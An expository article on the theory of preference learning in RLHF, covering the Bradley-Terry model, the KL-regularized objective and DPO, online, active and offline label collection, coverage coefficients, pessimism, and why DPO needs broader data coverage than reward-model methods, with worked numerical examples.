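# Sample complexity of online and active preference collection in RLHF

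## What is being learned, and what counts as a sample?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores what the model does, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in city traffic. People can compare answers instead, because someone who could not define a good answer can often tell which of two is better. Two groups independently proposed learning from such preferences in 2011, and the method is now a standard way to fine-tune large language models.

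The comparisons are expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) reports that zephyr-7b-beta, a fairly small open chat model, was trained using a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. Meta's Llama 2 project started with 1.5 million. Sample complexity theory is about how many comparisons are enough to guarantee a model close to the best one, and whether a learner that picks its own questions needs fewer.

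### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a child asks a language model why the sky is blue, and the model can give only three responses. Response a explains the scattering of light in simple words, response b is a correct paragraph from a physics textbook, and response c repeats the common mistake that the sky reflects the sea. Let their true values to the child be 2, 1 and 0. The model currently gives a with probability 0.05, b with 0.35 and c with 0.60.

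In general, a prompt x comes from a prompt distribution, and a policy π assigns a probability π(a|x) to each possible response a. A language model is a policy in this sense. The model before preference training is the reference policy, π_ref. The values 2, 1 and 0 are rewards, written r(x,a), and the learner never sees them. It sees only preference labels: an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. Nearly all the theory assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model,

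P(a beats b | x) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Response a's reward is 1 higher than response b's, so an annotator prefers a with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and wrongly picks b about one time in four. Response a's reward is 2 higher than c's, so the annotator prefers a to c with probability 0.88.

The formula depends only on differences in reward. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 would produce the same labels, so no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level. That level isn't needed to find the best policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged under the objective given below.

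The formula also explains why small differences take so many labels to detect. If two responses differ by 0.1, the better one wins 52.5% of the time, and telling that apart from a fair coin takes on the order of 1/0.025² = 1,600 labels. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number, which is the source of the 1/ε² in many of the bounds. Very large differences are hard to distinguish from one another using labels, since leads of 5 and 6 produce win rates of 99.3% and 99.8%.

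Most proofs assume some structure in the reward, because otherwise comparisons on one prompt would give no information about the reward on another. They usually assume a linear reward, r(x,a) = ⟨θ, φ(x,a)⟩, where φ is a known vector of d features and θ is an unknown vector of d weights. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) suggests using a pretrained language model without its last layer as φ. With a linear reward, the number of comparisons needed can depend on d instead of on the vast number of possible texts.

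### The objective

Training does not simply maximize reward. A pure maximizer would give the single top-scoring response every time, and Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the maximizer of a "safety" reward tends to refuse every question. An estimated reward is also least reliable on responses unlike those that annotators have compared. The standard remedy is the KL-regularized objective,

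J(π) = E[r(x,a)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))],

where a comes from π, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) under π, a measure of how far π has moved from the reference policy. Notation varies between papers: Xiong and colleagues write η for the coefficient of the KL term, and others write γ. Here the coefficient is always β, and η always means 1/β.

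The objective has a closed-form solution:

π*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. To check it, solve this equation for r and put the result into J. What comes out is

J(π) = β · E[log Z(x)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x))].

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the best policy, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly β times its divergence from π*.

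For the child's question the solution looks like this:

| Response | Reward | π_ref | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (simple and correct) | 2 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| b (textbook) | 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| c (wrong) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.004 |

At β = 1 the trained model still gives the wrong answer almost a third of the time. At β = 0.25 it mostly gives a response that the reference policy produced once in twenty attempts. Training can produce something new when β is small, but collecting the data is also harder then. In this example, only 3.5% of the pairs generated by the reference policy would compare a with b, versus 20% of those generated by the β = 0.25 solution.

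### From the objective to DPO

The original way to pursue this objective has two stages. The learner fits a reward model to the labels by maximum likelihood, then runs a reinforcement learning algorithm against the fitted reward. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to merge the stages, called direct preference optimization (DPO). Taking logarithms in the closed-form solution gives

r(x,a) = β log(π*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + β log Z(x).

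For a language model Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, far too large to compute. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels from r(x,a) − r(x,b), and the Bradley–Terry model needs nothing else. Replacing π* with a trainable policy π, and writing a⁺ for the preferred response in each labelled pair and a⁻ for the other, the negative log-likelihood of the labels becomes the DPO loss:

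L(π) = −Σ log σ( β log(π(a⁺|x)/π_ref(a⁺|x)) − β log(π(a⁻|x)/π_ref(a⁻|x)) ).

The quantity β log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) thus acts as an implicit reward. In the table, at β = 1, it is log(0.19/0.05) ≈ 1.35 for response a and log(0.50/0.35) ≈ 0.35 for b, and the difference of 1 is a's true lead over b. Each training step raises the probability of a⁺ and lowers that of a⁻. The steps are largest for pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly.

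### Who chooses the questions

Research on how to choose comparisons began before its use on language models, with the dueling bandits problem that Yue and Joachims studied in 2009. As Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) describe it in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a learner faces K options, or "arms", and repeatedly picks two of them and sees which one wins. Later work added a context that changes from round to round. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) applies this setting to language models by treating the prompt as the context, the responses as the arms, and the annotator as the judge of each duel. The language-model case differs in that there are far too many arms to try each one, and the Bradley–Terry model rules out cycles (a usually beats b, b beats c, c beats a). The general dueling problem allows cycles, which can leave no best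 arm.

Four protocols for collecting labels recur in the literature.

In the offline protocol, every label exists before training starts. Someone collects prompts, draws two responses to each from π_ref or another model, and has annotators label all the pairs. The learner fits a policy to this dataset and cannot choose the prompts or responses. The quality of the policy therefore depends heavily on coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents the responses a good policy would give.

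*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the online protocol as a series of rounds. In each round, a prompt arrives from the prompt distribution, the current policy π_t generates two responses, an annotator labels the pair, and the learner adds the labeled pair to the data and computes π_(t+1). The learner influences the responses only through its policy, which may simply fit the data so far or may include a bonus for exploring uncertain responses. In one of many variants, from *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024), one response comes from π_t and the other from π_ref.

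Practical systems label a large batch between updates because people take time to answer. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse a version in which each update uses only the newest batch. They note that such methods are, strictly speaking, only partly online. They prefer "on-policy", which means that the responses come from the current policy but doesn't specify when they are labelled.

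Under the active protocol, the learner chooses which comparisons to have labeled. In the algorithm of Das and colleagues, it searches all prompts and all pairs of responses for the comparison whose outcome it is least sure of, requests that label, refits its reward estimate, and repeats until it reaches a limit of T labels. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) also lets the learner choose prompts and responses during learning, but evaluates the final policy on prompts the learner did not choose. Ji and colleagues give the learner less control. Prompts arrive at random, and the learner picks two responses and then decides whether to request a label.

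The hybrid protocol starts from an offline dataset and adds new labels, which Xiong and colleagues divide into T batches of m. Before each batch, the learner updates a pair of policies on all the data collected so far. It then draws m prompts at random, takes one response per prompt from each policy, and requests the labels. Llama 2's training followed this pattern and kept the original 1.5 million comparisons in the training mixture throughout.

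### What the papers count

"Fewer samples" can mean fewer responses, response pairs, labels or rounds of data collection, and an algorithm can reduce one of these while increasing another. For example, if a run has 10 rounds with 500 prompts each and two responses per prompt, and the learner requests labels for 40% of the pairs, it generates 10,000 responses and forms 5,000 pairs, but annotators supply only 2,000 labels.

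Which count matters most depends on what is scarce. Human labels cost money, and every extra round means another wait for annotators. If a second language model does the labelling, labels become cheap and the computing needed to generate responses matters more. Ji and colleagues therefore report query complexity, the number of labels requested, separately from how well the learner performs along the way, and *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) likewise treats the two as goals to balance. Interactions can far outnumber labels. In a small simulated task with several decisions per attempt, *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) reports about 2,000 steps in the environment but only about 150 questions to the teacher.

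Sample complexity, unless qualified, means the number of labelled comparisons that guarantees a shortfall of at most ε. Query complexity is the term used when the learner can decline some of the labels.

### Suboptimality, regret and the conversion between them

The suboptimality of a finished policy π̂ is its shortfall from π*, J(π*) − J(π̂). In the example with β = 0.25, the untrained reference policy has J = 0.45 and π* has J = 1.28, so the reference policy's suboptimality is 0.83. Papers define suboptimality differently, which affects comparisons between their theorems. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the KL term and averages over prompts. Das and colleagues also leave out the KL term but use the worst prompt, which makes their guarantee harder to achieve and a failure easier to produce.

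Regret adds up the shortfalls of all the policies used during learning:

Regret(T) = Σ (J(π*) − J(π_t)), for t = 1 to T.

Regret matters when real users receive the responses, so Li and colleagues use suboptimality for the training stage and regret for deployment. Each round involves two responses, however, and definitions differ on whether both count towards regret. The common definition in dueling bandits averages how far the two fall short of the best response, so regret stops growing only when the learner compares the best response with itself. Ji and colleagues count only the first response, arguing that a user shown several candidates will take the best one. The learner can then use the second response purely for information.

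A regret bound can be converted into a sample complexity by averaging. Suppose an online algorithm collects one label per round and its expected regret after T rounds is at most C√T. A policy drawn uniformly at random from π_1, …, π_T then has expected suboptimality Regret(T)/T, which is at most C/√T, and this bound falls to ε once T reaches C²/ε². With C = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is 40,000 comparisons. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Chen and colleagues apply Markov's inequality, which replaces ε with δε and so raises the count to C²/(δε)². If regret grows more slowly, fewer comparisons are needed, and if it never exceeds a constant R, then R/ε suffice in expectation. Where the regret counts only one response per round, the policy must be drawn from those that generated that response.

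A guarantee on the final policy does not by itself guarantee low regret. An active learner may use its whole budget on informative comparisons between poor responses and end with an excellent policy, but its regret will have grown in proportion to T. For dueling bandits, Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe the usual fix, which is to find the best arm with high probability and then play it against itself in all remaining rounds. If the search takes N comparisons and each adds at most 1 to the regret, the expected regret is at most about N + 1, but the learner must be given T in advance to set the confidence level of the search.

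## When is a fixed preference dataset enough?

Theorists describe the coverage of a fixed set of labelled pairs with a coefficient. The number of pairs an offline learner needs to find a good policy grows in proportion to that coefficient.

### Two measures of coverage

The simpler measure is a density ratio. Write μ(a|x) for the share of response a among the dataset's responses to prompt x. The coverage of a policy π is

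C(π) = max π(a|x)/μ(a|x), over all prompts and responses.

The coverage coefficient C of a policy π equals 1 if π itself generated the data, and it is infinite if π can give a response that never occurs in the data. Chen and colleagues point out that with one prompt and a policy that always gives the same response, C is one divided by that response's share of the data. Single-policy coverage means that C is finite for one good policy, usually the best, while global coverage means that C is finite for every policy the learner might choose. Guarantees for DPO generally need global coverage.

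If the reference policy generates both responses in every pair for the earlier example of the child's question, the simple explanation a makes up 5% of the responses, so the policy that always gives a has C = 20. C is about 2.9 for the policy that always gives the textbook paragraph b. For the KL-regularized solutions, C is 3.8 at β = 1 and 17.7 at β = 0.25.

Counting how often each response appears can be misleading, however, because labels reveal only differences in reward. Suppose half the labels compare a with b and the other half compare c with a fourth response d. Each response makes up a quarter of the dataset, so C is at most 4 for every policy. But adding 10 to the rewards of both c and d would leave the probability of every label unchanged, so no amount of such data can show whether the best response is in the first pair or the second. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*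 (2014) represents the data as a graph that joins two items if they have been compared, and shows that the data cannot identify the rewards unless the graph is connected. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that the estimation error depends on the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records how often each pair occurs. This problem does not arise if the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same policy, because any two responses that occur in the data can then be compared with each other.

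For linear rewards, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, measure coverage directly on pairs. Let z_i be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in pair i, and let

Σ = (1/n) · (z_1 z_1ᵀ + … + z_n z_nᵀ).

This matrix is the covariance of the feature differences, and it records the directions in which the labelled pairs differ. For a policy π, let u(π) be its average feature vector minus a fixed reference vector v. The coverage is then

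Λ(π) = √( u(π)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ u(π) ).

To measure how much better π is than the reference, the learner must estimate θ in the direction u(π). If few labelled pairs differ in that direction, Λ is large.

We can compute Λ for the child's question by giving each response two features, one for simplicity and one for correctness. Response a is (1, 1), b is (0, 1) and c is (0, 0), and the true weights (1, 1) reproduce the rewards 2, 1 and 0. When both responses are drawn from the reference policy, 3.5% of pairs compare a with b, 6% compare a with c and 42% compare b with c. The rest pair a response with itself and contribute nothing to Σ, whose rows are (0.095, 0.06) and (0.06, 0.48). With c as the reference, Λ² is 10.8 for a and 2.3 for b, so learning the reward difference between a and c takes roughly five times as many labels as learning the difference between b and c.

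Λ² plays the same role as C, but it can be far smaller when responses share features. Suppose the example also has a response d that is simple but wrong, with features (1, 0), and that half the labels compare b with c and half compare d with c. Response a never appears, so its density ratio is infinite, but its Λ² is only 4 because the learner can estimate its reward by adding the value of simplicity to the value of correctness. This works only if the reward is linear in those features.

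The reference vector v matters because preference labels don't identify the absolute level of reward. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so the labels contain no information about the first feature, and with v = 0 the coverage number can be arbitrarily large. Setting v = (1, 0) makes it at most 1 without affecting the choice between the responses. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

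### How accurate is the fitted reward?

The usual first step is maximum likelihood. The learner picks the weights θ̂ that make the observed labels most probable, by minimizing −Σ log σ(⟨θ, z_i⟩) with each z_i pointing from the rejected response to the preferred one. If Σ is invertible, the bound of Zhu and colleagues says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

√( (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*) ) ≤ c · κ · √( (d + log(1/δ))/n ).

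Here θ* is the true weight vector, c is a universal constant, and κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of σ over the reward differences that the model allows. When Σ is not invertible, adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to it gives a similar bound with an extra term.

The proof bounds the error in θ̂ by comparing the curvature of the log-likelihood with its gradient at θ*. The curvature in any direction is at least 1/κ, scaled by how much the data vary in that direction, so a large error in θ̂ would greatly lower the likelihood. The gradient at θ* is an average of n independent noise terms with mean zero, and its size relative to Σ is about √(d/n). Noise that small can move the maximum only a short way from θ*, and dividing the gradient's size by the curvature gives the bound.

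The square of the left-hand side is the mean squared error of the predicted reward differences over the n pairs in the dataset. So maximum likelihood estimates reward differences accurately on pairs like the ones annotators saw. The guarantee is much weaker for other pairs, and those may determine which response ranks highest.

Zhu and colleagues also analyze rankings of K responses, which annotators produced for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that the estimate from these pairs still converges, but that fitting whole rankings gives a lower variance in large samples.

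### A good fit that picks the wrong response

Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses to one prompt:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of the n labels, n − 1 compare response 1 with response 2, and one compares response 2 with response 3. Response 4, the best, is never compared. But it differs from response 3 exactly as response 1 differs from response 2, so the n − 1 labels also give an accurate estimate of its lead over response 3. With response 3 as the reference, Λ for response 4 is √(n/(n − 1)), which is almost 1.

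Only the single label measures the first feature. The annotator prefers response 2 to 3 with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. When that happens, the fitted weight on the first feature is usually positive, and responses 1 and 2 appear better than 3 and 4. A greedy policy, which gives the response with the highest fitted reward, then loses at least 1. More labels on the first pair don't correct this. Zhu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy's expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every n > 1.

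The same thing can happen with numerical scores. Chen and colleagues consider two options with true average scores of 1 and 0, where the dataset contains N − 1 noisy scores of the better option and one noisy score of the worse. The worse option has the higher observed average at least 7.5% of the time, however large N is. In both cases the learner treats poorly measured and well measured responses alike, and taking the maximum favours estimates that are too high by chance. Zhu and colleagues connect this with the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues observed in 2022, where training against a learned reward first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

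### Pessimism

The remedy is to choose by the lowest reward consistent with the data. Write f for the right-hand side of the maximum-likelihood bound. The learner considers every weight vector within distance f of θ̂, measured relative to Σ, and scores each policy by the worst of them. For linear rewards the worst case has a formula:

V̂(π) = ⟨θ̂, u(π)⟩ − f · Λ(π).

The first term is the policy's estimated lead over the reference, and the second is a penalty for poor coverage. In the four-response example, Λ is about √n for responses 1 and 2, which cancels the 1/√n in f, so their penalty never shrinks. The penalty on response 4 does shrink, and with enough labels the pessimistic learner picks it.

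The guarantee needs coverage of only one policy. Let π_max be the policy that gives the highest-reward response to every prompt (Zhu and colleagues leave out the KL term), let V be the true lead over the reference, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest V̂. Then

V(π_max) − V(π̂) = [V(π_max) − V̂(π_max)] + [V̂(π_max) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The second bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximizes V̂. The third is at most zero because, with probability 1 − δ, V̂ never exceeds V. That leaves the error at π_max, which is at most 2f · Λ(π_max). Errors on bad policies can only make them look worse than they are, and that does no harm. A suboptimality of at most ε therefore requires a number of labels on the order of

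κ² · Λ(π_max)² · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The factor 1/ε² is the usual one for averaging out noise, d is the number of unknown weights, and Λ² accounts for data that were not collected with π_max in mind. The factor κ² reflects how little information a label gives when one response is far better than the other. It is about 90 if rewards can differ by 2 and over 22,000 if they can differ by 5. The argument also works with any other policy in place of π_max, so the guarantee compares the learned policy with every policy at once, and it is tightest for policies the data cover well.

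No method can do much better in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues construct a family of problems with d/3 prompts and three responses to each. A fraction 2/Λ² of the labels compare response 1 with response 3, and the rest compare response 2 with response 3. For each prompt, response 1 is either slightly better or slightly worse than response 2. A learner needs enough of the rare comparisons to tell which, so any learner's worst-case suboptimality is at least a constant times Λ√(d/n). This lower bound matches the upper bound in d, Λ and n. Rewards in the construction are small, so the lower bound does not show that the factor κ² is necessary.

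Computing V̂ requires a confidence set, which is impractical to construct for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues see the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy as a rough substitute, since it keeps the trained policy near responses that the data cover. Chen and colleagues describe a more deliberate method, value-incentivized preference optimization. Its offline version fits a reward to the labels while favouring rewards under which even the best policy gains little over a chosen calibration policy. The substitution used to derive DPO turns this objective into the DPO loss plus a term that raises the probability of responses from the calibration policy.

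### Beyond linear rewards

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the guarantee to any class G of bounded reward functions that contains the true one. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, finds the reward in G with the highest likelihood and keeps every reward whose log-likelihood is within a set margin of that maximum. It then returns the policy with the best worst-case lead, across the kept rewards, over a reference distribution of responses. This last step is computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the likelihood constraint with a penalty and training the policy and reward against each other by gradient steps.

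Without features there is no matrix Σ, so coverage needs a new definition. For a candidate reward r, let e_r(a, b) be its error on the difference between two responses, [r*(a) − r*(b)] − [r(a) − r(b)], where r* is the true reward. The concentrability coefficient of a target policy π is

C_G(π) = max over r in G of E[e_r(a, b)] / √( E[e_r(a′, b′)²] ),

or zero if that is negative. In the numerator a comes from π and b from the reference distribution, while in the denominator (a′, b′) is a pair from the dataset. The coefficient is large if some reward in the class predicts the dataset's comparisons well and still misjudges π. For linear rewards it is no larger than Λ, provided the denominator averages over the actual pairs. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws and the reference is the distribution of the second one, its square is at most the density ratio of π to the distribution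 of the first. For an unrestricted class, the worst case reaches that ratio.

The resulting sample complexity is on the order of κ² · C_G(π)² · log(N/δ) / ε², where the bracketing number N counts the essentially different preference models in the class. For linear rewards, log N is about d, and the bound matches that of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. The coefficient C_G(π) is zero if π is the reference distribution. Using the data's own distribution as the reference therefore guarantees, with high probability, a policy at least as good as the one that generated the data.

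Zhan and colleagues also prove that this kind of coverage is necessary. Over all problems in which the best policy's density ratio is at most C, there is a data distribution for which every method's worst-case expected suboptimality is at least a constant times the smaller of C − 1 and √((C − 1)/n). Reaching a small suboptimality ε therefore requires about (C − 1)/ε² labels, even if the learner knows the distribution of one response in each pair. This ratio is for complete responses. When a response has several steps, good coverage of each step separately is not enough in general, although *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) recovers a step-level guarantee under extra conditions.

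Kim and colleagues prove a related lower bound for every method that learns only from pairs sampled from the base policy, and this bound also grows with the coverage coefficient. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that an infinite coefficient makes consistent improvement impossible without further assumptions.

### One comparison in a thousand

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labels for one prompt, each comparing a standard response s with an alternative. One alternative, t, appears in 8,000 comparisons and has a reward 0.5 above that of s. Another 200 alternatives appear in 10 comparisons each. One of these, g, has a reward 1 above that of s, and the other 199 have rewards 0.5 below it. The rewards have no shared structure, so labels on one alternative give no information about another.

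The density ratio among the alternatives and Λ² with s as the reference are both 1,000 for g and 1.25 for t. Ranking the alternatives by fitted reward gives the same order as ranking them by the share of comparisons they won.

The pessimistic learner needs a lower limit on each true win probability. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, allows it to subtract √(log(201/0.05)/(2m)) from the win share of an alternative with m labels. All 201 limits are then valid together with probability at least 95%. The subtraction is 0.64 for 10 labels and 0.02 for 8,000. A typical dataset might look like this:

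| Alternative | Reward relative to s | Wins / labels | Win share | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.5 | 4,980 / 8,000 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| g | 1 | 7 / 10 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| luckiest poor response | −0.5 | 8 / 10 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The greedy learner chooses the lucky poor response and falls 1.5 short of g, while the pessimistic learner chooses t and falls 0.5 short. Any one poor response wins 8 or more of its 10 comparisons less than 1% of the time, but there are 199 of them, and in 53% of such datasets at least one has a strictly better record than g. The greedy learner's expected suboptimality is therefore at least 0.8.

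The drawback of pessimism here is that it passes over g even in datasets where g has the best record, because 10 labels are too few to distinguish g from a poor response that got lucky. If win shares match the true probabilities, g's lower limit overtakes t's once g has about 330 labels, which takes 330,000 comparisons at this rate. If g appeared in half the comparisons, it would take only 660.

### Sufficient conditions, and why the data cannot confirm them

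A fixed dataset is enough to achieve the 1/ε² rate when four conditions hold. First, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards, so κ is finite. Second, the true reward belongs to a class of limited complexity, such as linear functions of d known features. Third, the labelled pairs cover the difference between one near-optimal policy and some reference, so Λ or C_G is finite for that policy. Fourth, the learner is pessimistic, or uses another method to avoid choosing poorly covered responses whose rewards are overestimated by chance. The number of labels must then exceed a constant times κ² · Λ² · (d + log(1/δ))/ε², with C_G² and log N replacing Λ² and d for a general class. KL regularization can improve the rate and relax the fourth condition. For example, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives an offline guarantee without pessimism. Coverage is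 still required, and *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) assumes it for the optimal policy.

The third condition is hard to check because it refers to a near-optimal policy, and the learner does not know which policies are near-optimal. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls the corresponding assumption for games "conceptually circular". Suppose the dataset compares s only with t, annotators usually prefer t, and a third response h never appears. If h is worse than both, t is the best response and the dataset covers it well. If h is better than both, h is the best response and the dataset does not cover it at all. The labels have the same distribution in both cases, so no statistical test on them can tell the cases apart. Assumptions about shared features can rule out one case, but the labels on s and t cannot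 confirm that those assumptions hold for h.

Global coverage does not have this problem for linear rewards, because the learner can compute Σ and check Λ for every policy. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes a similar distinction for ordinary reinforcement learning with observed rewards. It shows that covering the optimal policy may be enough to find a good policy but not to verify that it is good. The paper's condition for verification essentially requires the data to cover every policy, though clearly bad policies need much less coverage than good ones.

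Knowing how the data arose can help bound C. If the reference policy generated the responses, rewards lie between 0 and R, and the target is the KL-regularized solution, then C is at most exp(R/β). For the child's question, this bound is about 7 at β = 1 but almost 3,000 at β = 0.25, so it is useful only when β is fairly large. Steier recommends estimating coverage before trying to improve a policy offline, and not deploying the result when coverage is poor. A pessimistic learner can also report V̂(π̂), which is a lower bound on its policy's improvement over the reference policy if the first two conditions hold. This bound can justify replacing the reference policy, but it doesn't show how much better the best policy would be.

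## Why do direct methods such as DPO need broader data than reward-model methods?

DPO and two-stage RLHF can fit the same labels equally well but treat responses missing from the data very differently. The DPO loss depends only on ratios between the probabilities of the labelled responses, so it doesn't directly limit how much probability the policy moves to responses outside the data.

### Probability outside the data

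Suppose the reference policy answers the child's question with the textbook paragraph b half the time and the wrong answer c half the time, and never produces the gibberish string g. At β = 1, the KL-regularized solution gives b with probability 0.73 and c with probability 0.27. Another policy gives b with probability 0.073, c with 0.027 and g with 0.90. Its probabilities for b and c are both a tenth of the first policy's, and this common factor cancels in the DPO loss, so no number of labels comparing b and c can distinguish the two policies. But the second policy's KL divergence from π_ref is infinite because it produces g, so its J = −∞.

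Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that this can happen even without the cancellation. They assume that DPO's implicit reward matches the true reward, including its absolute level, up to a mean squared error ε_dpo on responses from π_ref. In their example, π_ref covers two of three responses, and the policy sets the implicit reward of both too low by √ε_dpo. The probabilities of those two responses then sum to less than one, and the unseen response gets the remainder. With β = 0.1 and √ε_dpo = 0.01, the remainder is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, so J is again −∞.

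The proof shows that an accurate fit allows such a policy, but not that training would produce it. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call it unclear whether DPO could output the policy. Real language models also give every text a nonzero probability. If π_ref gives g a probability of 10⁻¹², the divergence in the gibberish example is about 25 instead of infinite. The policy is still terrible, and g will almost certainly be missing from the data.

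Global coverage solves the problem. If no policy's density ratio to π_ref exceeds C_glo, Song and colleagues show that

J(π*) − J(π_DPO) ≤ constant · C_glo · √ε_dpo.

The DPO policy's shortfall is at most the error in the estimated reward difference between a response from π* and one from the DPO policy. The estimate is accurate when both responses come from π_ref. Drawing one response from π* instead multiplies the mean squared error by at most C_glo, and drawing the other from the DPO policy multiplies it by at most C_glo again. With a maximum likelihood fit to n labels, the mean squared error falls as 1/n, so the number of labels needed for a shortfall of ε grows as C_glo²/ε².

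### What a bounded reward changes

Two-stage RLHF needs less coverage if the learned reward always lies between −R′ and R′. The trained policy maximizes average learned reward minus β times its KL divergence from π_ref, so it must score at least as high on this objective as π_ref, whose divergence is zero. Their average learned rewards differ by at most 2R′, so the trained policy's divergence is at most 2R′/β. Because this bound is finite, the trained policy cannot give any response that π_ref never gives.

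The data then have to cover only policies within that distance of π_ref, which is called partial or local coverage. The bound has the same form as for DPO, with C_glo replaced by the largest density ratio among these nearby policies. This ratio is never larger than C_glo and can be much smaller. It can still be enormous, because KL divergence is an average, and a small average allows very large ratios on rare responses. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the divergence can be as high as 20. Single-policy coverage is enough for methods with explicit pessimism, but Song and colleagues conjecture that it is not enough for KL-regularized RLHF.

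Two-stage RLHF loses its advantage if the learned reward is unbounded. A reward model that can give g an arbitrarily high score leads the policy to produce g every time, so two-stage RLHF fails on the same example as DPO. Song and colleagues defend the assumption of a bound because engineers routinely clip or normalize learned rewards. DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), has no natural bound. But removing every policy whose divergence exceeds 2R′/β would give DPO the same guarantee, so the guarantee depends on limiting the policy, not on having a separate reward model.

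*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum regardless of coverage or the number of labels, which seems to contradict the separation between them in Song and colleagues' analysis. But the theorem assumes exact optimization, reward models and policies that can express the same reward functions, and a policy class that contains the best unrestricted DPO policy. Song and colleagues' separation arises because they allow DPO implicit rewards that the bounded reward model cannot express.

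### Fresh responses are not fresh labels

"Online" has a narrower meaning here than in the protocols described earlier. The policy generates new responses during training, but a learned reward model scores them and no annotator sees them. The KL term comes from the probabilities that the policy and π_ref assign to these responses. A run that starts with 10,000 labelled pairs and generates a million responses has still used only 10,000 labels. Swamy and colleagues add that generating responses cannot create new information about human preferences. It does provide information about the policy, such as how often it produces gibberish. The separation between DPO and RLHF therefore isn't evidence that collecting labels adaptively helps.

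Song and colleagues use unlabelled responses to repair DPO. Their method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), minimizes

L(π) + λ · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))],

where L is the DPO loss and λ sets the strength of the extra penalty. Each training step computes L on a batch of labelled pairs. It also samples responses from the current policy and lowers the probability of those that the policy favours much more than π_ref does. In the gibberish example, nine out of ten of these samples would be g, so the penalty would act on it at once. Samples from π_ref would never contain it.

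| Method | New responses during training | What evaluates them | New human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | Nothing | No |
| RL on a fixed reward model | Yes | Reward model and KL term | No |
| HyPO | Yes | KL term | No |
| On-policy DPO with new labels | Yes | Annotators | Yes |

Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4%. HyPO still won less often than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, so controlling the divergence doesn't account for all of RLHF's advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that learned reward models may also generalize better.

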